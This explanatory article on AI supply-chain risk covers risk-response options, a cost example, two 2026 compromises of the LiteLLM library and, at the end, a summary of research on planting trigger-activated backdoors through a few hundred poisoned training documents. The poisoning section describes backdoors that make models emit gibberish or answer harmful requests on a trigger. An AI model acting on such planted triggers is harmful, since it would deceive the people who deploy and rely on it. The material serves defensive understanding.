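# How AI supply chains are compromised, and how organisations mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept the risk

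## What an AI supply chain is, and the four ways to answer its risks

An AI supply chain is the data, models, software, hardware and services that an organisation gets from others to build or run an AI system, along with the companies and volunteers who provide them. Few organisations make every component themselves. A bank or a shop that offers an AI assistant has usually bought or downloaded most of the components, and its suppliers have bought or downloaded much of what they sell. Those who supply a component are called upstream, and those who use it, directly or through others, are called downstream.

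Sharing components makes AI cheap to adopt but also gives attackers an indirect way in. A supply chain compromise is deliberate tampering with, or takeover of, something an organisation gets from others, so that harm reaches those who rely on it. An attacker who alters a popular component doesn't need to break into each user's systems, because users install the altered version themselves. The reach of a compromise is how many organisations and systems it can harm, and how badly. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) gives tampering with model repositories, training infrastructure and software as examples of threats that securing an individual model cannot address.

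An organisation that depends on such components can respond in four broad ways. It can make the harm less likely or less severe (mitigate), make someone else bear part of the loss (transfer), stay away from the component or the activity (avoid), or knowingly live with the risk (accept).

### Tracing an assistant back to its suppliers

A furniture shop might have a customer-service assistant on its website that looks up a customer's order and replies when they ask where it is. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (October 2025), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security agency, divides the supply chain behind a product like this into five parts.

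The data comes from the model's developer and from the shop. The developer gathered a very large body of text, much of it from the public web, and trained the model on it. The shop then added old customer chats for further training and help pages for the assistant to consult. The shop may know almost nothing about the developer's data, even if it knows its own well.

The developer makes the model. The shop either pays to use it over the internet or downloads a copy from a model hub, a public site for sharing models and datasets. Hugging Face is the largest hub. Someone other than the developer may have changed the downloaded copy, since hub users often adapt a model and upload the result.

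Software connects the model to the website and the order database. The shop's engineers chose a handful of libraries for this, and each library has dependencies, meaning other software that it needs to run. Many of these are indirect, which means they arrive through another dependency and nobody at the shop chose them.

All of it runs on hardware, mainly graphics processors with their own drivers and firmware (the software built into a device). The shop probably rents this hardware in a data centre. The fifth part is outside services, which the Australian Signals Directorate describes as ranging from data hosting to running the entire AI system. A shop that buys a finished assistant from a vendor still depends on the other four parts, but the vendor chooses them.

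Data poisoning means planting material in training data to change how the resulting model behaves. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training that determine its output. A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model or program that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

| Part | Ways in |
|---|---|
| Data | Poisoned training examples; text that the model mistakes for an instruction |
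| Models | Malicious code packed into the saved file; weights altered to plant a backdoor |
| Software | A tampered library; a malicious package whose name imitates a trusted one |
| Infrastructure and hardware | Malicious or tampered drivers and firmware |
| Third-party services | A break-in at the provider, at its own suppliers, or through systems its customers share |

The Australian Signals Directorate also covers attacks on the finished model, such as inputs crafted to evade a spam filter or questions that extract private training data. These attacks are not supply chain compromises because they require no upstream tampering, although upstream choices affect how well a model withstands them.

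The division fits AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, rather loosely. If the shop lets its assistant issue refunds, it may install an agent skill, a package of instructions and often code that gives an agent a new ability. The skill is part software and part outside service. Guidance on agents is still being developed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, and the Australian agency links its own list of risks to that catalogue. In November, NIST released a new draft that concentrates on agents (NIST, 2026).

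### Compromise, flaw and outage

Very different events at a supplier can look alike to the shop, because in each case the assistant misbehaves or stops working. NIST's 2011 guide *Managing Information Security Risk* (SP 800-39) sorts the sources of threats into hostile attacks, human errors, and natural or man-made disasters. Only hostile attacks can amount to a compromise.

If the assistant quotes the wrong returns policy because someone labelled the old chats carelessly, that is a flaw. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance lists low-quality and biased data as a risk but marks the entry "not an intentional attack". Programming mistakes are also flaws, even when they are serious. Researchers have found critical weaknesses in several major AI libraries that could let an outsider steal access credentials or run their own code. The same guidance also describes a true compromise from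 2024, in which attackers tampered with a published AI library and people who installed it unknowingly installed cryptocurrency-mining software. In an outage, nobody has altered anything, but the service is unavailable because, for example, the supplier's data centre has flooded or the supplier has gone out of business.

The distinction matters because the right response to one event can be the wrong response to another. A firm can usually fix a flaw by installing the supplier's update quickly. But if attackers have tampered with the update, installing it causes the harm, and a firm that waits a few days may avoid it. A standby supplier helps during an outage but doesn't fix a flaw in software the firm still uses.

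The categories are connected, because an attacker can use a flaw to break into a supplier and alter its product, which is a supply chain compromise. If the attacker instead uses the same flaw against the shop's own copy of the software, the shop has been attacked, but nobody has tampered with its supply chain.

### What a model adds to ordinary software risk

Much of this would be familiar to anyone who secures conventional software. For instance, the Australian Signals Directorate says hardware risks mostly mirror those of other computer systems. The model is the exception, because nobody can tell how it will behave by reading its files.

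A reviewer who has a conventional program's source code can, at least in principle, follow what the program will do with a given input. A model's file consists mostly of weights, billions of them in a large model, and no line in it sets out how the assistant handles refunds. If someone has poisoned the model so that it approves every refund when a customer types a certain phrase, a reviewer can't discover this by reading the file, because the behaviour appears only when the weights process an input. This is why malicious changes to a model, as the Australian Signals Directorate warns, can be hard to detect before testing. Testing can also miss a backdoor, because the model performs normally until it meets the trigger, and a tester who does not know the trigger has to find it by chance.

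The difference is one of degree. Much commercial software is sold in a compiled form that customers cannot easily read, and even careful reviewers miss things in very large programs. But specialists have established methods for taking a compiled program apart and tracing what it does. Methods for explaining a model's behaviour are less mature, and the Australian Signals Directorate describes the field as still evolving.

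Some model file formats can carry code that runs as soon as a user loads the model. Formats that hold only weights prevent this, and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends them wherever possible because they rarely have significant downsides. These formats do not affect how the weights make the model behave.

Provenance, meaning evidence of where a component came from and who built it, has a similar limit. A digital signature or checksum can confirm that a file is the one its publisher released, but it cannot reveal changes made before publication. The Australian guidance makes this point about datasets, and it applies equally to models. For example, if a developer unknowingly trains a model on poisoned data and then signs it, the signature will still be valid.

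Other remedies are also partial. Engineers can train several models on different data and investigate any whose answers diverge. They can trim or retrain a downloaded model, which may disrupt hidden malware but often reduces the model's performance somewhat. Customers can sometimes check ordinary software by rebuilding it from its published components and comparing the result with the supplier's version. Checking a large model this way would mean repeating its training, which few customers could afford.

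### Risk, tolerance and the four responses

An organisation that cannot inspect everything it depends on has to decide which risks to spend money on. The vocabulary for that decision comes largely from NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Its opening chapter, *Framing Risk*, defines risk as a "composite measure" of how probable an event is and how serious its consequences would be. A likely event with minor consequences may therefore pose a similar risk to an unlikely disaster. When both probability and severity have been quantified, the usual starting point is to multiply them, though the definition does not require this.

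NIST gives several reasons why third-party components make risk harder to measure. The developer and the organisation that deploys the system may use different risk metrics, the developer may not disclose its metrics, and customers may combine the component with other things in ways that further complicate measurement. NIST adds that failure to measure a risk does not mean the risk is either high or low.

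Published figures on how often AI systems are compromised are only modestly useful. The Australian Signals Directorate cites one survey in which around 65% of organisations had felt the effects of an AI-related data leak and another in which 13% had reported breaches of their AI systems. Much of that gap is probably due to differences in what the surveys asked. The directorate also cites research in which around a quarter of organisations had been victims of data poisoning, but it warns in the same guidance that poisoning is hard to detect, so the figure may partly measure what respondents suspect.

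Whether a risk is acceptable depends on an organisation's risk tolerance, which NIST defines as its readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives. NIST's framework does not prescribe a level of tolerance. A hospital and a furniture shop could agree on the odds that a software library is compromised and reasonably make different decisions about using it.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the framework's list of recommended outcomes, includes the four responses under MANAGE 1.3: "Risk response options can include mitigating, transferring, avoiding, or accepting." The entry doesn't cover how to choose among them, and the older *Managing Information Security Risk* is more useful for that.

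Mitigating a risk means reducing its likelihood or the harm it would do. The furniture shop might scan new libraries before installing them, which lowers the likelihood of a compromise. It might also let the assistant read orders but not issue refunds, which limits the damage if one happens. NIST treats mitigation as the response to any portion of a risk that an organisation cannot accept, avoid, share or transfer.

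Transferring a risk means making another party bear some of the loss, through a contract, insurance or law. NIST warns that transfer reduces neither the likelihood of a harmful event nor the harm that follows. If a thief copies the shop's customer addresses, insurance may cover the shop's financial losses, but the thief still has the addresses.

Avoidance suits a risk that exceeds the organisation's tolerance. In NIST's example, an organisation wants to link two networks, concludes that no practical safeguard would make the link safe enough, and decides to carry data across by hand on storage devices. e-Governance Academy's *Risk Treatment and Security Controls* adds that avoidance also makes sense when the other options cost more than they are worth. For the shop, avoidance could mean replacing one library, dropping one supplier, or going back to human staff. The AI framework allows for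 the last option, since NIST asks organisations to weigh viable alternatives that do not use AI.

Acceptance means knowingly keeping a risk without further action. It suits risks within the organisation's tolerance, such as the risk of a major earthquake at a data centre in the north-eastern United States. NIST also allows for accepting much larger risks under pressure, as when agencies share very sensitive information with emergency crews to stop an imminent terrorist attack. An organisation cannot accept the risk from an indirect dependency it has never discovered, though it is still exposed to that risk.

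These responses can follow one another within days. In one NIST example, an organisation in an emergency accepts an unfiltered connection to an outside communications provider for a limited time. It then cuts the connection, searches its systems for anything that came through, and installs permanent controls for such connections.

Some risk usually remains after any response, and this is called residual risk. *Manage*, NIST's companion handbook to the framework, counts transferred risks as residual alongside accepted ones. This makes sense given the warning about transfer, because the event can still happen and harm someone downstream. NIST therefore suggests that organisations record which risks they have accepted, transferred or barely mitigated, and set up procedures for telling the relevant parties downstream. If suppliers did this consistently, the furniture shop would learn which risks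 its vendor had decided to tolerate on its behalf.

### Where the four responses came from

The AI framework's four responses come from general risk management, where similar lists are older and vary in length. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes the general risk standard ISO 31000, gave seven options in 2009, and BCMpedia's *Risk Treatment* reproduces them. An organisation can avoid the activity, take more risk to pursue an opportunity, remove the source of the risk, change its likelihood, change its consequences, share it with other parties, or retain it "by informed decision". Changing the likelihood and changing the consequences make up what NIST calls mitigation. Removing the source is close to avoidance but can be less drastic, because a shop that replaces a suspect library removes the source and keeps its assistant.

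NIST's own lists differ. *Managing Information Security Risk* has five responses because it separates transfer, which shifts the entire liability to someone else, from sharing, which shifts a portion. NIST's glossary entry *risk response* gives those five alongside the shorter list from another NIST report, NISTIR 8286. That report has the same four responses to a negative risk as the AI framework, and associates sharing with opportunities instead. In the shorter list, "transfer" therefore has to cover partial arrangements too. Most insurance is partial, so the ISO term "sharing" describes it more accurately.

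NIST is revising the AI framework. In July 2025 the White House told it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST (2026) released a draft successor, SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment on 9 December. SI stands for "super intelligence", because President Donald Trump issued an executive order in September 2026 directing federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Version 1.0 remains the finished edition.

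### Four responses to one library, in dollars

NIST increasingly encourages organisations to express technology risks in money or other terms that let executives compare them with other business risks. This is one aim of its draft guidance on cybersecurity and supply chains, announced in *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026). The following small calculation shows how this works, using only invented figures.

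The furniture shop relies on a library that has a 5% chance each year of causing a $2 million loss. If the shop accepts the risk, its expected loss is 5% of $2 million, or $100,000 a year. This is an average over many years, and in any single year the shop loses either nothing or $2 million.

Controls costing $20,000 a year would cut the chance to 1%. The expected loss falls to $20,000, for a total of $40,000. Insurance costing $60,000 would cover 80% of the loss and leave the shop to pay $400,000 if the worst happened. Five per cent of $400,000 is $20,000, so the total is $80,000. Replacing the library would cost $150,000 a year and, for simplicity, carries no risk of its own. (Real substitutes do carry some. The ISO definition in BCMpedia includes a note that treating one risk can create others.)

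| Response | Yearly cost | Chance of the event | Loss the shop would bear | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | $0 | 5% | $2,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Mitigate | $20,000 | 1% | $2,000,000 | $40,000 |
| Transfer | $60,000 | 5% | $400,000 | $80,000 |
| Avoid | $150,000 | 0% | $0 | $150,000 |

Mitigation has by far the lowest expected cost. That result depends on how well the controls work, which is often the least certain input to the calculation. The controls have to bring the chance below 3% to cost less than the insurance. If they did nothing, the shop's expected cost would be $120,000 a year, more than if it had accepted the risk.

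The calculation changes if the shop could not survive the loss. Suppose it can raise at most $1 million in an emergency, and the business is worth $10 million to its owners. A $2 million loss would then close the shop and cost its owners $10 million. Accepting the risk now has an expected cost of $500,000. Mitigation costs $120,000, which is $20,000 for the controls plus 1% of $10 million. Insurance still costs $80,000, because the shop can raise $400,000 and stay open. Insurance is now cheaper than mitigation, so the cheapest response has changed even though the threat is the same.

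Even these sums may understate the case for caution. An average loss is a good guide for an organisation that can take the same risk many times, but a bankrupt firm can't try again. A 1% chance each year amounts to nearly a 10% chance over ten years, and with no controls the ten-year figure is about 40%. Risk managers call the most an organisation could lose and still continue its risk capacity, which is different from the amount it is willing to lose. NIST's draft guidance includes an updated treatment of risk capacity. A response that leaves a possible loss above that limit deserves suspicion, however low its expected cost.

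The insurance in this example is also suspiciously cheap. The insurer would collect $60,000 a year and pay out an average of $80,000, which is 5% of the $1.6 million it covers. An insurer that believed the 5% figure would charge more than $80,000, and the shop's total would then exceed the $100,000 expected cost of acceptance in the first calculation. Insurance normally costs more on average than the losses it covers, and firms buy it to survive losses that would otherwise bankrupt them.

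The shop could also combine the controls with insurance. The controls reduce the insurer's average payout to $16,000, so a premium of $25,000 would be plausible. Adding $20,000 for the controls and $4,000 for the expected uninsured loss brings the total to $49,000. That is $9,000 more than the cheapest option in the table, but the largest loss the shop could face falls from $2 million to $400,000.

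The shop can transfer the risk only if an insurer offers such a policy and its terms cover a failure that began at a supplier. An insurer may decline if thousands of its other clients use the same library, because it would face correlated loss, meaning losses that hit many organisations at once because they share a supplier. The shop would then have to choose between controls alone and the $150,000 replacement. Once the calculation includes ruin, the replacement costs only $30,000 a year more than controls alone, and it removes the remaining 1% chance that this library closes the business.

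## LiteLLM: a widely used AI library compromised twice in 2026

LiteLLM is open-source software that lets one program use AI models from many companies. Each company expects requests in its own format, and LiteLLM translates between them. According to LiteLLM's documentation, programmers can call more than 100 models using only OpenAI's format, and the software can retry a failed request or send it elsewhere. The furniture shop could use it to move its assistant from an expensive model to a cheaper one without rewriting the website. Programmers usually download LiteLLM from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public library of Python software. PyPI's *Incident Report* puts installations at 15 to 20 million a week.

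Many organisations run LiteLLM as a gateway, a server through which all their applications reach the AI services they pay for, so that they can set budgets and keep logs in one place. The gateway needs a key for each service, much like a password, and anyone who holds a key can run models at the owner's expense. For this reason, Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, considers the keys in a gateway the most valuable in an organisation's AI systems.

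Criminals can profit from such keys even if they don't want the victim's data. In "LLMjacking", they run AI models through someone else's account, and the owner is billed. In *Off Guard*, Shriki (2026) reported that nearly one in ten of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet accepted a default master key or required no key. Those gateways were misconfigured, but the attackers who altered LiteLLM itself in March and October 2026 could also reach gateways that were configured correctly.

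### March: a compromised scanner and a stolen token

The March attack began with Trivy, a free tool that scans software for known weaknesses. On 19 March a hacking group known as TeamPCP used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of it, according to Boost Security Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*. The group also made all but one of the version labels of a companion tool point to malicious code. That tool runs Trivy automatically for projects on the code-hosting site GitHub.

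LiteLLM's maintainers ran the Trivy scanner in their build pipeline, the automated system that tests, packages and publishes new code. HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* reports that the pipeline didn't specify a version of Trivy, so it ran the compromised one. The scanner found the project's PyPI publishing token, which lets a program upload releases without a person logging in, and sent it to the attackers.

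On 24 March they used the token to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. They uploaded them directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's pipeline, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The attackers had not changed the source code on GitHub, so a user who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, from the software company Mozilla.ai, treats such a mismatch between source code and published package as a warning sign in itself.

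The malware searched each machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, then encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Version 1.82.8 also contained a type of file that Python reads whenever it starts, so the malware could run even when nobody was using LiteLLM. Attackers can use credentials stolen this way to take control of other packages. PyPI traces malicious releases of telnyx, another Python package, to the same Trivy compromise.

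Researchers disagree about whether the attackers chose LiteLLM because of its role in AI. Trend Micro, a security company, found that TeamPCP's campaign ran across five software distribution channels and did not specifically target AI infrastructure. A HackerNoon writer thinks it was no coincidence that the group attacked a package with access to so many AI keys. Both may be partly right, because the compromised scanner collected credentials from whoever ran it, but the group could still choose which to exploit first.

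ISA Cybersecurity's *Five Lessons Learned from the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* goes further and calls the AI label a trap, because it could lead firms to pick the wrong controls. That criticism is fair with regard to how the attackers got in, since they didn't poison a model or its training data and the same method would have worked on an accounting package. AI matters more to what they could steal, because a gateway holds keys to many paid services.

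### How long the March release was available, and whom it reached

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. The first user report arrived 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI quarantined the package 1 hour 12 minutes later, blocking further downloads. PyPI gives the total time from upload to quarantine as 2 hours 32 minutes.

PyPI used these figures to estimate what share of installations fetch the newest version automatically. LiteLLM is normally installed about 1,700 times a minute, which would be roughly 258,000 times over the period of the attack. The 119,000 malicious downloads are 46% of that, and PyPI gives a range of 40–50%. The estimate is rough because it compares one Tuesday with a weekly average, but it still suggests that a very large share of users hadn't fixed a version and so got the newest one.

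Many accounts instead repeat the estimate of about 40 minutes in LiteLLM's notice, which the maintainers wrote while they were still investigating. The notice says the packages went live at 10:39 UTC, and HackerNoon similarly puts the quarantine at around 11:25. Counting PyPI's 2 hours 32 minutes from 10:39 puts it at about 13:11. LiteLLM's notice also tells users to check anything they installed up to 16:00, well after its own estimate of when the exposure ended.

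PyPI's figure is the better one to use. PyPI carried out the quarantine, and its download count is hard to reconcile with a 40-minute window, which would require almost 3,000 malicious downloads a minute, far above LiteLLM's usual traffic from all users combined. The difference matters because a firm that checked its installation records for only the first 40 minutes could have missed an infection.

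The number of downloads is also a poor measure of the number of victims. One build server may fetch the same package many times a day, and security companies download suspicious packages to study them. But a firm may also download a package once and copy it to hundreds of machines.

Five months later, on 11 August, the security company CloudSEK published an estimate of the victims, according to *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies* (Paddo, 2026). CloudSEK had used stolen data that the attackers left in public to reconstruct a list of more than 2,500 organisations and around 434,000 build pipelines. The reported names include Nvidia, Samsung, Siemens and the London Stock Exchange Group.

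The estimate has since spread as a count of LiteLLM's victims, including in OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide*, an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary. But 434,000 pipelines is more than three times the number of malicious LiteLLM downloads. Shared copies could explain part of the gap, but more likely the data covers the wider campaign. The CyberSec Guru's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* likewise attributes the exposure of thousands of organisations to the Trivy compromise. Appearing in the data also doesn't show how much harm an organisation suffered, though at least one company, the AI training-data supplier Mercor, did report a breach connected to LiteLLM.

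Australian police have since charged two men who they allege belong to TeamPCP.

### October: the project's own pipeline builds the malware

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), the maintainers' root-cause analysis, traces the second attack to 27 May, when someone mistakenly published a configuration file containing a master key on GitHub. The key gave access to an internal system that LiteLLM used to run AI agents. The team soon noticed, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. An attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days after the key was published.

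The agents in that system needed access to GitHub because they wrote code and proposed changes to LiteLLM's projects. The team had given them an unrestricted token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The attacker copied it and gained control of every project the company kept on GitHub. Two-factor authentication didn't stop the attacker, because GitHub issues this type of token after the user has passed that check.

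The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that on the evening of 10 October the attacker ran short jobs inside LiteLLM's projects to extract more secrets, then deleted the records of those jobs within minutes. The jobs gave the attacker tokens belonging to two engineers.

Eleven days later the attacker tried to change where the release pipeline got its code. The project's approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to turn the rules off. The pipeline then took its code from a GitHub account called "Berri-AI", one hyphen different from the real account, "BerriAI".

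The attacker still needed two approvals to publish. Normally an engineer starts a release, and an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office approves it. That week, the team had let any two engineers approve a release so that it could publish fixes more often. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would also have let the attacker remove the two-approval rule. They think the attacker used separate tokens to draw less attention.

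The pipeline built, signed and published version 1.107.0 at 11:39 UTC on 21 October. Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported it 27 minutes later. It was still before dawn in California, and LiteLLM's team learned of the attack shortly before 13:00. PyPI quarantined the package at 13:23, 1 hour 44 minutes after its release. The container images, which bundle LiteLLM with everything it needs to run, stayed available until 14:20 because the team had to wake the people who could remove them.

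This malware also ran whenever Python started. Cornelißen says it collected browser passwords, tokens for AI programming tools and the AI providers' keys in the gateway's database, among other things. It also installed a backdoor.

Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the cloud security company Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen credentials for Amazon's cloud service to see which AI models each account could use. Wiz said this matched LLMjacking. Victims therefore had less than three hours after PyPI's quarantine to replace their keys before those first tests. By 26 October no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

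The October attacker has not been identified, but the interest in AI services is much clearer than it was in March. Jensen and Wang found that the intruder searched LiteLLM's internal systems mainly for keys to AI models. In *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys*, Heaton (2026) counted six technology suppliers, including LiteLLM, that disclosed leaked secrets between 14 and 21 October. Another of the six, the hosting company Railway, believes the attack on it was part of a series of intrusions aimed at AI provider keys. A third, Zeabur, had replaced its credentials after a breach in August but missed some administrator tokens dating from January 2024. In October, an intruder used leaked internal credentials to read about 3.2 million of its customer records, and Zeabur is now closing.

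### Why the hardening after March did not prevent October

After the first attack, LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* set out a plan to use four isolated environments: two for different kinds of tests, one for security scans and one for publishing, so that a compromised scanner would have no publishing token to steal. The team also began replacing its stored PyPI token with short-lived credentials. The new pipeline was in use by 30 March. LiteLLM announced that it was adding build provenance to its releases, and it started signing its container images.

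On 30 October LiteLLM published *What we are changing after October 21*, a post about why this work had not prevented the second attack and what the company would do next. The main reasons are fairly clear from the root-cause analysis a week earlier.

The March hardening protected the pipeline from a malicious tool running inside it and made it harder to publish from outside it. In October, the attacker had the organisation owner's permissions and could change the pipeline's instructions. Those permissions came from a token stored in an experimental agent system, and isolating the tests from the publishing step did not protect that token.

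LiteLLM said in its first incident notice that the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls". Jensen and Wang's account suggests that these controls were not very independent, which matters because several controls offer little more protection than one if a single credential can disable them all. The same owner's token let the attacker switch off the approval rules and steal the engineers' tokens, and could also have let the attacker remove the requirement for a second approver.

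The team also failed to revoke the leaked key, a routine step that would have closed this route, even though it had correctly identified the key as one to revoke. An outside audit does not rule out such an omission. LiteLLM announced an updated SOC 2 Type 2 report, an auditor's assessment of a company's security controls, on 8 September, when the leaked key still worked.

During the emergency, LiteLLM removed almost everyone from its GitHub organisation and began replacing all its credentials. In November it changed how often it publishes releases and began trialling a version with long-term support. It also worked with the security firm Trail of Bits to find and fix weaknesses in its code.

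### Testing five controls against both attacks

The two attacks are a rough test of the controls that security guides most often recommend, some for organisations that install LiteLLM and others for its maintainers.

| Control | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing exact versions | Protects users who did not update during the attack | Protects the same group, but not users of movable container labels |
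| Waiting three days to install | Protects users of the Python package | Protects users of the Python package; containers need a separate delay |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | Would probably have prevented the upload | No protection |
| Signatures | Could have exposed the upload, if releases had carried them and users had checked | No protection |
| Limiting the secrets a machine can reach | Could have kept the publishing token from the scanner; reduces users' losses | Could have kept the owner's powers from the attacker; reduces users' losses |

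**Fixing exact versions.** A project that fixes, or "pins", its dependencies installs the same versions every time until someone changes them. This gives a firm fewer chances to pick up a bad release. The two malicious releases were on PyPI for a combined 4 hours 16 minutes. A firm that updated LiteLLM once a month at random times would have had about a 0.6% chance over the year of installing either one. Servers that fetched the newest version every hour would have installed both.

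Pins also have to cover indirect dependencies. *Anatomy of a Supply Chain Attack* describes how Callum McMahon, at the company FutureSearch, got the March malware without choosing to install LiteLLM, because a code editor plug-in had fetched it. PyPI recommends a lock file, which lists every package in an application with a checksum for each. The installer rejects a file that doesn't match its checksum, even if the version number is right.

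Version labels can also be moved to different code. TeamPCP moved Trivy's existing labels to malicious code, so a project that had pinned one of them could still receive the malicious version. Pinning the code's unique fingerprint avoids this. LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected by the March attack because its builders had pinned its dependencies. But in October the attackers published infected container images too, and the labels "latest" and "main-stable" both pointed to them.

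A firm can **wait before installing** new releases by setting its installation tools to ignore anything published in the past few days. PyPI uses three days as its example, about 28 times as long as the March release was available. A one-day delay would have been enough in both attacks. However, a delay for Python packages doesn't cover container images, and an old label can point to new code, as happened with Trivy.

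Waiting to install a new release is risky when that release fixes a vulnerability. Penligent, a security company, reports that another firm, Sysdig, saw attackers try to exploit one LiteLLM flaw about 36 hours after the public warning entered a widely used database. A firm that waited three days to update could have been exposed for another 36 hours. PyPI therefore recommends pairing the delay with a scan for known vulnerabilities, and some update tools already exempt security fixes from the delay. LiteLLM has started giving customers fixes for its most severe flaws privately before publishing them, because a public fix can show attackers how to exploit the flaw.

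**Short-lived publishing credentials.** Thieves could use LiteLLM's stored PyPI token because it kept working after they took it. PyPI's alternative, Trusted Publishing, gives an approved pipeline a new, short-lived credential for each release. LiteLLM would then have had no long-lived token for the Trivy malware to collect. The malware might still have requested a temporary credential if it was running in the publishing step, which is one reason to keep scans separate from publishing.

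LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing after March. This made no difference in October because the approved pipeline did the publishing with its normal access, so the attacker didn't need to steal a publishing credential.

To sign a release, a publisher computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. Users check the signature with the matching public key. If anyone alters the file after signing, the fingerprint changes and the check fails.

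Such a check could have helped in March, when the attackers uploaded their files from outside the pipeline, because a user who expected the pipeline's signature would have noticed that it was missing. But a signature protects only users who check it, and LiteLLM began signing its container images only after that attack.

In October the malicious code entered LiteLLM's pipeline before the signing step, so the signature was genuine. The signature showed that the pipeline had built the release, but not that the code was harmless.

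A more detailed provenance record might have helped a little by revealing the extra hyphen in "Berri-AI", but only if it named the source code's account as well as the pipeline, and users compared that name with the correct one. In November LiteLLM switched from signing with a stored key to a method that doesn't need one. Thieves can no longer steal the signing key, but an attacker who controls the pipeline could presumably still use it to sign malware.

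Organisations can **limit the secrets a machine can reach**. A security scanner does not need a publishing token, and an agent that proposes code changes does not need an organisation owner's permissions. Narrower access would have interrupted both LiteLLM attacks before they reached its users.

Users can apply the same principle to their own machines, and it is the only one of the five controls that still helps after the malware has run. If a build server can reach only the test database, malware on that server cannot take the password for the customer database.

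A gateway is harder to protect in this way because it can't work without the AI providers' keys. The furniture shop could still give its gateway separate keys that work for nothing else, set a low spending limit on each, and keep the gateway away from the order database. The limits would cap the bill a thief could run up, and the shop could cancel the stolen keys without interrupting its other systems. It would need a list of those keys and someone responsible for cancelling them, since LiteLLM's own team identified the right key in May but left it active.

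### If everyone waits, who finds the malware?

A common objection to installation delays is that they depend on other people not waiting. If every firm waited three days, the malware might go unnoticed until then and infect everyone at once.

The March attack gives this objection some support. McMahon, an early user, published the first warning after his computer happened to run out of memory and he traced the problem to LiteLLM. PyPI received 13 reports from concerned users, but the first took well over an hour to arrive. Malware that caused no visible fault might have gone undetected for longer.

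The usual reply is that security scanners check new releases without waiting. Researchers who work with PyPI regularly scan its packages, and they can examine a release without installing it on a machine that holds real secrets. In the telnyx attack, reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic quarantine. In October Machluf reported the malicious LiteLLM release within 27 minutes. Routine scanning could explain that speed, but so could an infected customer alerting a security company.

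The reply is mostly persuasive, because a delay gives scanners time to work and leaves fewer victims if they succeed. But automatic quarantine is not always fast. The telnyx release stayed up for 3 hours 42 minutes, longer than either malicious version of LiteLLM. Scanners can also miss malware that hides its purpose or stays inactive for several days. A delay helps most against attacks like these two, in which the malware starts stealing at once and someone notices within hours.

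## Poisoned training data: how few documents it takes

Someone who wants to poison a language model may only need to publish text where its developer will collect it, whereas the people who altered LiteLLM first had to steal credentials. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the text in a huge collection, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). Developers then fine-tune the model on much smaller sets of examples so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests.

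Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that is an enormous amount of text, so the danger seemed to shrink as models grew. In October 2025, researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published an experiment that contradicted this conclusion for a simple kind of backdoor.

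### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). Larger models normally need more text, so the team followed a common rule of thumb and used about 20 tokens per parameter, or about 260 billion tokens for the largest size. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount for their size. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the data and ran each combination of model size, data amount and poison count three times.

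The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the results, a measure of how unpredictable text is. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, even though the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

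The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in two follow-up tests. In one, the backdoor made a model switch from English to German. In the other, the team fine-tuned a finished model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Producing gibberish is much less harmful than stealing data or approving false refunds, and Anthropic describes the results as applying to "simple backdoors" that trigger low-stakes behaviour. The largest model was also much smaller than today's leading ones, and the pretrained models never went through the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a product, so the experiment doesn't show that the backdoor would reach customers. Later training may help, because the German backdoor slowly weakened when the team continued training on clean text.

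### Why a fixed count matters as datasets grow

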